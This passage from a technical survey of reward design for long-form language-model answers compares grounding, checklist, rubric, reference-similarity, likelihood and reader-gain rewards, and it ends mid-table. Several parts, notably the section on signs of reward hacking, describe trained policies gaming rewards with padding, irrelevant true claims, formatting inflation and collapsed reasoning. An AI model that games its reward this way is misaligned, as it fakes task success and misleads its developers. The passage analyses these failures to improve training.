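| Key points only: $C$ | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.712 | 36.0 |

Rewarding strict grounding nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less. Rewarding key points alone increased coverage, but left fewer than one in ten answers fully supported. The mixed rewards produced results between these two. The mixed reward that included the comparison improved on the starting model in both coverage and support, although the share of fully supported answers rose only from 21% to 27%.

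The published coverage figures are averages over four tests, and one of them, writing biographies from memory, skews the averages. The starting model scored 0.39 on that test, and every trained version scored below 0.05, including the one rewarded only for coverage. A different model in the study scored about 0.05 before any training, so the starting Qwen model's 0.39 may be the anomaly. This test accounts for about 70% of the apparent coverage loss from strict grounding. The fourth column excludes it, which reduces the loss from 0.125 to 0.05.

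The remaining effect comes from questions with a supplied document, where strict grounding cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 and the number of claims from 9.5 to 4.6. The trade-off is therefore real, but smaller for this model than the averages suggest.

The effect was more severe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both rewards that gave $G$ full weight without rewarding key points reduced its claims from 19.4 per answer to fewer than nine. In early runs, answers became so short within a few steps that the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones. With the reward split equally between grounding and key points, the share of fully supported answers still rose from 0.206 to 0.499, and coverage rose from 0.364 to 0.457. For this model, rewarding key points prevented most of the damage with almost no loss of support.

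The researchers also tested the Qwen models on creative writing, where the key-points-only version did best and the strict grounding version did worst. This is useful to know for a general assistant, but stories don't need factual support, so the result isn't a reason to drop the factual term for factual questions.

FULL would not rank first among the sample answers under any of the five rewards. If all eight key points are required, FULL's coverage score is 0.70, compared with 0.20 for SHORT, 0.30 for PADDED and 0.80 for INVENTIVE. But FULL has two false claims, so its $G$ is zero, the same as INVENTIVE's. Under the reward with all three terms, SHORT gets 0.58, INVENTIVE 0.42, FULL 0.38 and PADDED 0.12.

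Replacing $G$ with ordinary factual precision would correct the order, giving FULL 0.83, INVENTIVE 0.67, PADDED 0.60 and SHORT 0.58. This version isn't among the five, and a graded factual term has the weakness that true but irrelevant claims raise it. In this combination, however, they would have little effect. Adding 20 of them to FULL would raise its reward by 0.025, while covering its missing key point would add 0.04.

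### Why Binary RAR seemed to lose less

Binary RAR also gives an all-or-nothing reward, yet Chen, Asai and colleagues found that biographies kept nearly all their correct claims when the total number of claims fell by more than half. Several differences could explain why their policy lost so few correct claims.

The most obvious difference is what counts as an error. The judge in *From Refuse to Richness* must label a sentence unsupported unless a clear excerpt supports it, although it may also use general knowledge for questions without a document. Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of lacking clear support but only a 2% chance of contradicting a source. Under the stricter rule, a 20-sentence answer passes 12% of the time and a ten-sentence answer passes 35% of the time, so halving the answer nearly triples the expected reward. Under Binary RAR's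 rule, the longer answer passes 67% of the time and the shorter one 82%, so the policy gains much less by leaving things out.

Ignoring unsupported claims isn't enough to keep answers useful. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The policy exploited it by writing true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

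The training set-ups also differed. Binary RAR relied on a KL penalty to keep answers from becoming too short, whereas *From Refuse to Richness* lists no KL coefficient among its training settings. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped a run early if its score on a general test fell too far. AlpacaEval was one of these tests, so this rule would have ended a run whose answers became too short to be useful.

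The choice of test matters as well, which is clearest in an earlier paper from the Peking University and Xiaomi group. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a strict factual reward and no KL penalty. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims per answer:

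| Test | Share of claims correct | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from memory | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Questions with a document | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact, varied factual questions | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The same model gained correct claims on biographies but lost many on the other two tests. Cutting claims removes fewer correct ones when most of a model's claims are false than when nearly all are true. The count of correct claims for Binary RAR also comes from biographies, where only 29% of the starting model's claims were correct, so almost any strict reward would have looked harmless on that test.

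Binary RAR's stable AlpacaEval score is better evidence that it preserved useful content, because that test covers ordinary requests. The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of the milder rule, the KL penalty, the early stopping and a favourable test. Separating their effects would require training the same model under both rules with everything else unchanged.

### Penalties for thin answers

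Wang, Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for low information density from the reward because their policy might otherwise produce answers with too little information. A judge set the penalty at 1 for an answer that addressed the question with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some relevant additions, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one. The penalty had a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the factual term.

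Answers still became much shorter, as the table shows, probably because thin answers were safer. A thin answer that is certain to be correct earns 0.8 after the penalty, so a rich answer earns more on average only if it has over an 80% chance of containing no errors. With 20 independent claims, each would need about a 98.9% chance of being true. On the biographies, the model refused about 30% of the questions, which was safer still.

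The researchers tried two replacements for the penalty. One rewarded the policy when a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found its answer more informative than the starting model's. This hardly increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the trained model's shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many falsehoods. The other replacement rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original one, counting false claims as well as true ones. It made answers longer but had the lowest accuracy of the three methods on every long-form test.

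Some developers define information by how statistically unexpected a text is. *LongR* (2026) trains a model to reason with long documents, and rewards a passage of its reasoning by how much easier the passage becomes to predict once the document is available. When the researchers used the absolute change, the model wrote verbose or obscure passages, because text that is hard to predict at first leaves more room for improvement. Measuring the change relative to the passage's initial difficulty worked better.

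### Key facts from sources

Another way to measure informativeness is to take the key points from documents. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built RioRAG, a system for models that read web pages before they answer. They took 10,000 questions from a forum for plain-language explanations and discarded the human answers. For each question, a model extracts key facts from each retrieved page separately. It then removes duplicates and irrelevant items and merges the rest into one checklist. If sources disagree, the checklist can record both views.

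The base score $s$ is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. An answer of length $l$ above a limit $l_0$ loses part of that score:

$$r = s\,\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right]$$

The constants $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ control how fast the reward falls. For example, if $k=1$, $m=2$ and $\tau$ is 500 words, an answer 250 words over the limit keeps 78% of its score, and one 500 words over keeps 37%. The penalty applies only to the final answer, not the model's reasoning.

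On LongFact, the researchers measured fact recall and information density. Fact recall is the share of a reference answer's facts that the model's answer contains. Information density is higher when an answer states more facts in the same length.

| Training | Fact recall | Information density |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the same kind of web pages | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 102.7 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |
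| RioRAG without the length penalty | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| RioRAG with a checklist made from whole pages at once | 37.0 | 77.3 |
| Overall score from a 32-billion-parameter judge | 54.7 | 97.2 |

The length penalty raised recall as well as density, so answers can be short without leaving out facts. Without the penalty, answers grew very long while the reward barely changed. How the model made the checklist mattered even more. When it extracted facts from whole pages at once, the trained policy ended up worse than an untrained model.

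RioRAG's reward has no term for false claims, so INVENTIVE would get the maximum base score. Yet on a second benchmark the trained model's hallucination rate was 20.9%, compared with 37.0% for the untrained model. This is probably because the policy reads the same pages the checklist comes from, so the easiest way to cover a point is to repeat what a page contains. A model answering from memory can't do that, and the same reward might teach it to guess.

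### Key facts the model already knows

A checklist that includes facts the model never learned can encourage it to make things up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by building the checklist from the model's own knowledge. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, extract the claims and check them against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and minor details. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 true claims to a checklist of 11.

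During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the share of all items marked consistent. Precision is the same share with the missing items left out. These scores ignore claims outside the checklist, so a separate reward model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. That model was trained on claims labelled with Wikipedia's help, but it uses no documents when it scores an answer. Its accuracy on a balanced test was about 83%. The total reward also includes a length penalty and a small term from a model of human preferences.

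Changing the weights produced the same trade-off as in *From Refuse to Richness*. These are results for the 14-billion-parameter model on LongWiki, a test built from Wikipedia articles, with GPT-4.1's win rates on LongFact:

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | Factual precision | Recall | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
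| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but cut recall almost in half. The balanced weights improved both. The win rates near 95% were against a weak baseline, because the starting model had never learned to follow instructions and answered by imitating ten examples.

A better test of the checklist is to compare it with a reward that combines factual precision with the number of claims. Each reward was used to train a model that had already learned to reason. On LongFact, the policy trained with the checklist won 79.3% of comparisons with the starting model, and the policy trained with the claim-count reward won 70.3%. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 66.5% and 61.5%. The two policies had nearly equal scores for combined precision and recall on both tests. But recall here means the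 number of supported claims, up to a maximum of 32 or 64, so a policy trained to produce many claims should do well on it whether or not the claims matter. The win rates suggest that the checklist helped the policy choose better facts, although they come from a single judge.

The method also reduces computing time during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing its reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that checked every claim by searching as training ran.

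The main limitation of this design is that the checklist can include only points from the eight sampled answers. If none of them includes advice to pause a certain medicine before the operation, the checklist omits it too. The policy then learns to state more of what it knows, but gets no credit for admitting that something important may be missing.

### Charging for what the reader doesn't need

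Rewarding answers for covering key points corrects the bias towards short answers but can overcorrect, because an answer that tries to include everything is likely to cover more of those points. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found that models trained on rubric coverage alone won only 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model on one set of medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. The trained models' answers were more complete, but also wordier and less accurate.

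The FORK reward adds a stricter kind of precision. A part of the answer counts in its favour only if it is both correct and necessary. One grader checks correctness, and the rubric determines what is necessary. With this reward, coverage stayed about the same, answers became shorter, and the win rates rose to 68.0% and 74.1%.

FORK most closely matches the problem in the sample answers. PADDED scores 0.95 on factual precision because nearly all its claims are true, but it would score low on FORK's precision because most of them are unnecessary. INVENTIVE would lose credit for its false claims, and SHORT would still score badly on coverage.

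A simpler remedy is to subtract marks when an answer gets a key point wrong. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compares met-or-not marks on medical rubrics with a three-way mark that subtracts credit for incorrect content. Training with met-or-not marks produced a higher reward (about 0.79 against 0.75) but a lower average score on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). The three-way marks also led to the shortest answers of the versions compared. With met-or-not marks, a wrong attempt at a criterion scores no lower than leaving it out, so the policy can attempt every criterion without losing marks.

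Both methods still depend on a good list. If the rubric for the operation leaves out arranging a lift home, FORK may count that advice as unnecessary and train the policy to leave it out, even though the patient would want it.

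## Comparing the answer with a reference text

A scorer can compare the policy's answer with a complete reference answer, written beforehand by a person or a stronger model, instead of a list of key points. Large collections of such answers exist because developers use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce them word for word. Some developers first turn the reference into a rubric, but the rewards below use its text more directly. They measure either how closely the policy's answer resembles the reference or how probable the reference becomes after the policy has reasoned about the question.

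### Counting shared words

Researchers in machine translation have used BLEU since 2002. It counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. With several references, a sequence counts if it occurs in any of them.

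Suppose the reference contains "Stop eating solid food six hours before the operation". The same sentence with "two hours" scores 0.60, although it could endanger the patient. A correct paraphrase, "have your last meal at least six hours ahead of surgery", shares no three-word sequence with the reference and scores zero, or slightly more in versions that smooth out zeros.

The length factor $B$ is just as crude. If the reference is as long as FULL, it is ten times as long as SHORT, so $B$ for SHORT is exp(1 − 10), or about 0.0001. PADDED loses points because little of its material about hospitals appears in the reference. BLEU would therefore probably rank FULL above both SHORT and PADDED, which factual precision didn't do. But INVENTIVE could score almost as high as FULL if its falsehoods differ from the reference by only a word or two.

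Despite these faults, BLEU often agrees with people. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, using new references collected from other models. With five references, BLEU picked the user's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. With one reference, BLEU's agreement was over 72% if the reference came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 60.9% if it came from a model with half a billion parameters.

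The two answers in a pair often differed in obvious ways. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the right figure in both languages scored 0.18, and one with several contradictory figures scored 0.10. Both scores are low, but training only requires the better answer to score higher.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's BLEU scores were lowest. Most of the prompts they drew from were writing tasks. These are average scores on four tests of general requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

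| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Using BLEU as the reward gave the Qwen models most of the gain they got from the reward model, and BLEU was up to 48 times as fast to compute. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with BLEU did better than the other two trained versions on two of three factual accuracy tests and matched the version trained with the reward model on the third.

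The human evidence is weaker than the reported figures suggest, because they count ties as successes. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, respectively. The second rater therefore preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the other 47.5%. Unless that rater recorded very few ties, they preferred that model's answer more often than the BLEU-trained model's.

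### A small trained scorer

A trained scorer can recognise some paraphrases that BLEU misses. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PrefBERT, which has only 150 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 rated answers. It takes the reference and the policy's answer as input and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The input doesn't include the question, so PrefBERT can judge relevance only by comparing the answer with the reference.

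They compared it with two older measures of similarity. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of their words. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the prompts included plain-language explanations and general instructions. GPT-4 and four of the researchers rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
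|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model without a reference | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

The reward model's policy reached the maximum answer length by step 60. GPT-4 liked the result, but the human raters found it bloated. PrefBERT's policy did well with both. (Its published human average, 3.36, is lower than its average on each of the three datasets, so the true figure is probably higher.)

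The older measures were weak training signals. During training, the reward rose by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore, and the policies often gave generic definitions instead of doing what the prompt asked. The human raters scored both policies slightly above the starting model, while GPT-4 scored both below it. Training clearly hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, whose GPT-4 rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

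SFT did worst, probably because many of the references were casual and sometimes inaccurate Reddit posts. SFT trains the policy to imitate these posts, including their faults. Rewarding the policy for resembling them can preserve more of its existing behaviour, although it still encourages answers similar to poor references.

### Key words in order

Most of the words in a reference could change without making the answer worse. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, therefore keep only the words that carry its content. Their method, RLVRR, has a model list the key points an answer should address and extract short keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program finds them in the policy's answer and computes

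$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_m \text{ and } K'_m}{\max(|K_m|,\,|K'_m|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of key points, and $K_m$ and $K'_m$ are the keywords for point $m$ in the order they appear in the reference and in the answer. A common subsequence is a series of keywords that occurs in both in the same order, though other keywords may come between them.

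Suppose the keywords for fasting are "solid food", "six hours", "clear fluids" and "two hours", in that order. An answer that swaps the two times contains all four keywords, but at most two are in the right order, so it scores 0.5. Repeating all four keywords also halves the score, because the denominator grows to eight, and this prevents the simplest kind of keyword stuffing. But a program that only matches keywords would give full marks to "it is a myth that you must stop solid food six hours before and clear fluids two hours before".

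The other half of the reward is for style. A model writes small programs that check answers for measurable features of the reference, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight. No model has to score answers during training, so computing the reward added only 0.71% overhead compared with training on random rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 prompts, with references from GPT-4o-mini, and averaged five tests of open-ended requests:

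| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Checklist rubrics | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR did best, but it beat SFT with ten times the data by only about one point, which hardly supports the paper's claim that RLVRR "substantially outperforms" it. SFT on the larger set did average lower than RLVRR on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

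BLEU did worse than SFT in Jiang and colleagues' study, but Chang and colleagues found it better than SFT on both Qwen models. Chang and colleagues trained on prompts where the policy started far from the reference, while Jiang and colleagues chose prompts at random. Jiang and colleagues also used BLEU only as a baseline and may have tuned it less. In both studies, BLEU did worse than a reward model on the Qwen models, so it looks like a weaker substitute that takes less compute.

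### How probable the reference becomes

The second kind of reward needs no measure of similarity. The policy first writes its reasoning, the working that comes before the final answer. The scorer then puts the reference where the answer would go and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each of its tokens. If the reasoning was useful, the reference should have become easier to predict. (A related design takes the probabilities from a separate reader.)

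VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), multiplies together the probabilities that the policy assigns to the reference answer's tokens after its reasoning. The product is the chance that the policy would write the reference exactly. When only one wording is correct, this chance equals the average reward from sampling many answers and checking each for an exact match, so it gives the same training signal with less random variation. VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a multiple-choice test of many subjects from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for a policy rewarded by a trained verifier. But the training questions all had answers of fewer than seven tokens.

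A longer answer makes the product useless. Take a reference of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.80, and suppose better reasoning raises every probability to 0.81:

| Probability per token | Product | Log-probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | −66.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.81 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | −63.2 | 0.81 |

The better reasoning makes the reference about 40 times as probable, but both products of token probabilities are so close to zero that their difference has no effect on training. The log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, rises by 3.7, and the mean rises by 0.01.

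*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the reference's token probabilities because it is less sensitive to single tokens than the product. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score the reference gets when the model does no reasoning, so that the policy isn't rewarded just because a reference is easy to predict. Its Qwen2.5-7B policy averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning tests, compared with 49.4 for VeriFree and 52.6 for rule-based checking.

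### Scoring the answer or only the reasoning

Neither VeriFree nor RLPR scores the answer that a user would read. VeriFree trains the reasoning and the ability to produce the reference after it, so the policy doesn't need to write its own answer. In RLPR, the policy does write an answer, but that answer doesn't affect the reward. The update reinforces the answer along with the reasoning, so RLPR can reinforce a careless answer that follows good reasoning.

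Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring the answer back in. They ask how likely the policy would be to produce the reference, given that it produced this answer. To estimate that, they reuse the reasoning from all the rollouts for the same question:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a_i \mid s_j)\,\pi(a^{*} \mid s_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a_i \mid s_j)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer being scored, $a^{*}$ is the reference and $s_j$ is the reasoning of rollout $j$. The result is the reference's average probability, with more weight on reasoning that would also have led to $a_i$.

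In one mathematics problem, the correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, while 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. More likely, the reasoning that led to 13 often made 14 probable too. Such partial credit helps when answers differ only in wording, as with "No" and "Quantum physics is not deterministic", but is less desirable when the answer must be exact, as with a drug dose.

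| Reward | Does the visible answer affect the score? | What the update trains |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, PrefBERT, RLVRR | Yes | The whole response |
| VeriFree, log-probability | No | The reasoning, and producing the reference after it |
| RLPR | No | The whole response, including the unscored answer |
| Conditional expectation | Yes | The whole response |

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on non-mathematical questions with the conditional expectation reward averaged 48.7 on six tests, compared with 47.6 with rule-based checking and 44.9 with VeriFree. All of these tests had short answers. With long answers, $\pi(a_i \mid s_j)$ would be a product of hundreds of probabilities, so the answer's own reasoning would usually get nearly all the weight, and the reward would shrink to the same tiny product that VeriFree uses.

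### Meta's comparison on long answers

The Meta study *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested these rewards on short and long answers with the same two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The short answers came from two sets of mathematics problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The long answers came from Alpaca, which contains general instructions and responses, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs. Each had about 50,000 training examples.

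The study compared five rewards: the product of the reference's token probabilities, their mean, the log-probability, the log-probability per token, and JEPO. JEPO, from earlier work by Tang and colleagues, averages the reference's probability over a group of four rollouts before taking the logarithm. The baselines were SFT without reasoning and, for mathematics, ordinary reinforcement learning with exact matching.

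On short answers, all the rewards did about as well as exact matching or slightly better when the model always chose its most probable next token. Llama solved 42.7% of the MATH problems when trained with exact matching, 43.3% with the log-probability and 44.2% with the product. When it sampled its answers at random instead, it solved only 34.7% with the log-probability, compared with 41.4% with each of the other two.

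In the same experiment, training on the log-probability ended with a perplexity of 2.2, compared with 7.1 for the product and 13.9 for exact matching. Perplexity measures how improbable the reference is under the model, so lower is better. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. The logarithm heavily penalizes a model for assigning the right answer a probability near zero, whereas the product barely distinguishes a probability of 0.01 from zero.

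On long answers, the main measure was perplexity, where lower is better:

| Model and data | Before training | Product | Mean probability | Log-probability | SFT | Reasoning length in tokens, before training → log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
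| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

With the product as the reward, the policy learned nothing on proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. Rewarding the log-probability gave almost exactly the same results as SFT, because the policy did hardly any reasoning once the roughly five formatting tokens are subtracted from the reasoning lengths, and training it to produce a reference straight after the question is SFT.

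Kwiatkowski and colleagues trace the start of this decline to the untrained models, which predicted the reference better immediately after the question than after their own reasoning. Among 1,000 samples of reasoning for the same question, the reference tended to be less probable after longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured shorter reasoning from the first step. In mathematics, the reasoning became shorter at first, but its length then recovered.

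They tried a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for every token below a minimum length. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the reference harder to predict. They also tried first training a model to produce references after its own reasoning, so that it was used to having reasoning before the reference. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched SFT. Tang and colleagues beat SFT on long answers with JEPO after training for roughly ten times as long, so more computing power may be part of the solution.

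The researchers conclude that only log-probability rewards work well in every setting. That is fair for the product reward, but the mean reward came within 0.03 of the log-probability reward on every long-answer test, and models trained with it solved about as many mathematics problems. It was clearly worse only on perplexity for short answers. Jiang and colleagues also tried RLPR's mean-based reward on open-ended requests, where it beat SFT on the same prompts by less than a point. GPT models and automatic checks assessed those answers, so the finding that these rewards add little to SFT doesn't rest on perplexity alone. Perplexity by itself would be weak evidence because it measures how well a model predicts the reference, which SFT trains directly, and a model can write an excellent answer in quite different words.

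### The next chapter of a book

Ordinary text can also serve as a reference. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata, 2025) rewards a model for reasoning that makes a book's actual next chapter more predictable. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, this turns a collection of unlabelled books into training data for reasoning, because the books already contain the references.

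The reward applies to the model's reasoning, not to a chapter it has written. A useful idea about what a character wants should make the real chapter easier to predict. But the author could have continued the story in many ways, and reasoning that leads to a better twist than the author's would get a lower reward than reasoning that leads to the real one.

### One reference among many good answers

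Every reward in this section compares an answer with a reference text, but a patient could learn the same eight points from thousands of different answers. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that likelihood rewards make a policy overfit the wording of its reference, which does the most harm in open-ended tasks such as writing.

One reply is that the reference doesn't have to be the only good answer. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so the reference only has to be more like the good rollouts than the bad ones. BLEU's agreement with users suggests that it often is when answers differ a lot. This is less likely late in training, when all the rollouts are decent and the important difference between them may be a single number.

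Using several references helps modestly. Training on BLEU with five references gave a better model than training with most of the single references. Jiang and colleagues use three references and take the best match for each key point. VeriFree improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms of each mathematical answer. Even five references cover few of the ways to explain something well.

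Extracting the content removes most of the reference's wording from the comparison, but an answer that says "high blood pressure" still gets no credit for the keyword "hypertension". The style checks also reintroduce the reference's length and formatting as requirements.

Averaging the token probabilities limits how much an unexpected synonym lowers the reward. If one token in a 300-token reference has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.80, the log-probability of the reference falls by 4.4, but the mean probability falls by less than 0.003. The token that gives the number of hours without food also counts for only one three-hundredth of the mean, so averaging reduces the effect of a dangerous error as much as that of a harmless difference in wording of the same length.

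Huang and colleagues add a small bonus to RLPR's reward when the policy assigns its own answer a somewhat, but not much, lower probability than the reference. Their Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 70.9 on a writing test, compared with 67.5 without the bonus. It also gave more probability to reworded versions of correct answers. However, the bonus doesn't check that a different answer is correct. It relies on the assumption that an answer is probably right if the policy assigns it nearly as much probability as the reference.

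None of these replies helps when the reference is poor. Once a policy can write better answers than its references, any reward for resembling them will pull it back toward their quality. Choosing the source of the references is also partly guesswork. Chang and colleagues measured how well BLEU agreed with users for each source and how well the trained policy performed, and the correlation between the two was only 0.34.

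### Signs of reward hacking

Clear cases of reward hacking are harder to find with reference-based rewards than with judges or rubrics. After training on BLEU, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", but this can't have earned much reward because the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in the starting model. The policy trained on a reward model opened even more of its answers with "Sure!".

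After training with ROUGE-L, 8.6% of the two-word sequences in the policy's answers recurred, up from 4.7% before training. Since the reward hardly rose, this looks more like the effect of a weak signal than a successful exploit. An exploit is more plausible with PrefBERT, which may have been overrating headings and lists. The share of answers with structured formatting rose from 29% to 81% when it was used as the reward. The human raters found the formatted answers more readable, so the change may also have been a real improvement. Reformatting a set of poor answers without changing their content, as Jinyan Su did to test GPT-4o, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

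The loss of reasoning under log-probability rewards doesn't quite fit the definition, because the references did become easier to predict. But the policy raised the reward in a way that bypassed what the developers wanted to train. The developers noticed this because they also tracked the length of the reasoning. They couldn't have seen it from the reward curve alone.

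## Rewarding what a reader can do after reading

Instead of comparing an answer with a reference text, a scorer can give the answer to a reader, either a person or a model, and test what the reader then knows. The scorer checks the reader's responses against the known answer to each test question. This method doesn't depend on how the original answer was worded. For example, a patient who has learned when to stop eating can answer a question about it regardless of the wording they learned it from.

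### Measuring the gain

Let $y$ be the policy's text, $q$ a test question and $a$ its known answer. The reader $f$ gives each possible answer a probability, once without the text and once after reading it. The gain is the change in the log-probability of the truth:

$$\text{gain} = \log f(a \mid q, y) - \log f(a \mid q)$$

Suppose the question is how many hours before the operation a patient should stop eating, with four choices. A reader who is guessing gives the right one a probability of 0.25. If the text raises that to 0.90, the gain is ln(0.90/0.25), or 1.28. If a false statement lowers it to 0.05, the gain is −1.61. True but irrelevant sentences, such as a description of the hospital building, leave it at 0.25, so the gain is 0.

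If the reader's probabilities are right both before and after reading, the average gain over many questions and texts equals the mutual information between the text and the truth. This is how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the truth. A reader who misunderstands the text gains less, and one who starts with a misconception can gain more.

In GRPO, subtracting the group's average removes the second term, which is the same for every rollout, so a developer can simply reward the log-probability after reading. The second term is still useful for choosing questions, since the reader has no room to improve on a question it can already answer.

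To score the four sample answers, suppose a quiz has one four-choice question for each of the eight key points. The reader gives the truth 0.90 if the text states the point clearly, 0.50 if the text also contains a false claim that contradicts it, and 0.25 if the point is missing. The average gain depends on what the false claims are about:

| Answer | Each false claim contradicts a key point | False claims are about other things |
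|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| FULL | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| PADDED | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| INVENTIVE | 0.69 | 1.28 |

In the first case, FULL scores highest by a wide margin, and the reward needs no separate terms for precision, coverage and relevance. In the second, INVENTIVE scores highest because no question tests its falsehoods.

### Why the reward uses a logarithm

A policy is often uncertain about the truth, and the reward should encourage it to convey that uncertainty to the reader. Suppose that, given the policy's evidence, A is true in 60% of cases and B in 40%. The table compares texts that leave the reader with different degrees of confidence.

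| Probabilities the text conveys (A/B) | Average log of the probability given to the truth | Average probability given to the truth |
|---|---|---|
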